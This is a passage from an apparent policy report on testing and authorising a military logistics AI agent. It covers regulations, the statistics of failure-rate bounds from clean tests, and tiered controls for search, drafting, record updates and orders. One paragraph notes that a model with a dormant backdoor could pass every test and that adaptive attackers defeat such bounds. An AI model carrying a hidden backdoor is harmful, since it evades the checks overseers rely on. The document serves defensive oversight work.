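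NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for testing throughout a system's life, within clearly defined uses. This supports approving the readiness agent for a particular job, but the principles don't specify which controls it would need. The European Union's AI Act is much more detailed but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

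China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to improve the accuracy of their training data. They apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that an army runs only for its own staff. Governments can also keep military rules secret. The Pentagon's published strategy has a classified annex, so public documents can't show everything that an authorising official must consider.

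### What a clean test can show

Suppose the owners test the readiness agent on 1,000 old records with known answers and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003

If the agent failed more than 0.3% of the time, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. At 100,000 actions a day, that bound allows up to about 300 failures daily. The true number might be zero, but the test can't establish that.

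Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake. Software can run that many, but somebody has to prepare the right answer to each, which would take one person about five years at two minutes per record. The owners could reuse the records for each new model, although the test becomes less informative if they keep adjusting the agent to pass it.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 records were all slight variations on 20 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 20 trials, for which the upper bound is 14%.

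Even a bound based on 300,000 clean trials wouldn't cover an attacker who adapts, because the calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for cases that don't. A system with a dormant backdoor could pass every trial. The results of attack tests also depend on the attacker's skill, as the Gray Swan tests showed. A report on an attack test should give the number of attempts, the time spent and how much the testers knew about the defences.

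Results of tests on classified systems are mostly unpublished. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval for unclassified military work followed months of security testing, but the length of testing doesn't show how often the system makes errors. Some secrecy is justified because a list of failures would help attackers. Organisations with clearances can share evidence with one another, and the Department of Defense guide encourages this to avoid repeating tests. An official who receives another unit's results still has to check that that unit's records, tools and model resemble the ones awaiting approval.

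### Four uses of the readiness agent

Three hundred failures a day might be tolerable in a search tool but disastrous in a system that sends trucks out. The Five Eyes agencies recommend grading an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The readiness agent might have four uses, each needing the controls of the row above it as well as its own:

| Use | Likely harm from an error | Can someone undo it? | Controls to add |
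|---|---|---|---|
| Search: find records for an officer | The officer relies on a false record or misses a true one | Usually, with another search | Read-only access; source, date and trust label beside each passage; logs |
| Drafting: prepare the table for review | A wrong row reaches the commander | Yes, until the commander acts on it | Staging table; automatic comparison with the database; reviewers whose catch rate the owners measure |
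| Updating records: change official statuses | Other programs and agents copy the error | The record, but not decisions based on it | Integrity labels; a reference monitor; narrow endorsements; rollback of single rows |
| Triggering orders: request parts or send trucks | Wasted money, or an unsafe truck on the road | Sometimes before dispatch, rarely afterwards | Human approval of every order; limits on quantity; time to cancel; two approvers for the largest orders |

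Search carries the least risk. An officer can question a strange passage in the results, but won't notice if the search misses a fault report. For an important decision, the officer should also run an ordinary database query that lists every open fault.

Orders need further grading because they vary in how easily their consequences can be undone. A workshop can return an unnecessary gearbox, but nobody can undo a breakdown on a mountain road. The owners might let one officer approve a routine part but require two to approve a convoy. Officers should base their approval on current signed records, not on the agent's summary of them.

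The harm also depends on how people use the output. If a commander has only seconds to act on a search result, the owners should apply the same controls they would apply to orders, even though the agent has read-only access.

Agents tend to get more permissions once they prove useful. After six months of good tables, somebody may suggest letting the readiness agent order the missing parts. The model and servers would be the same, but the earlier tests would not have covered orders. Under the Department of Defense guide, a system should get a new authorisation if its risk changes, and adding an ordering tool would clearly change the risk.
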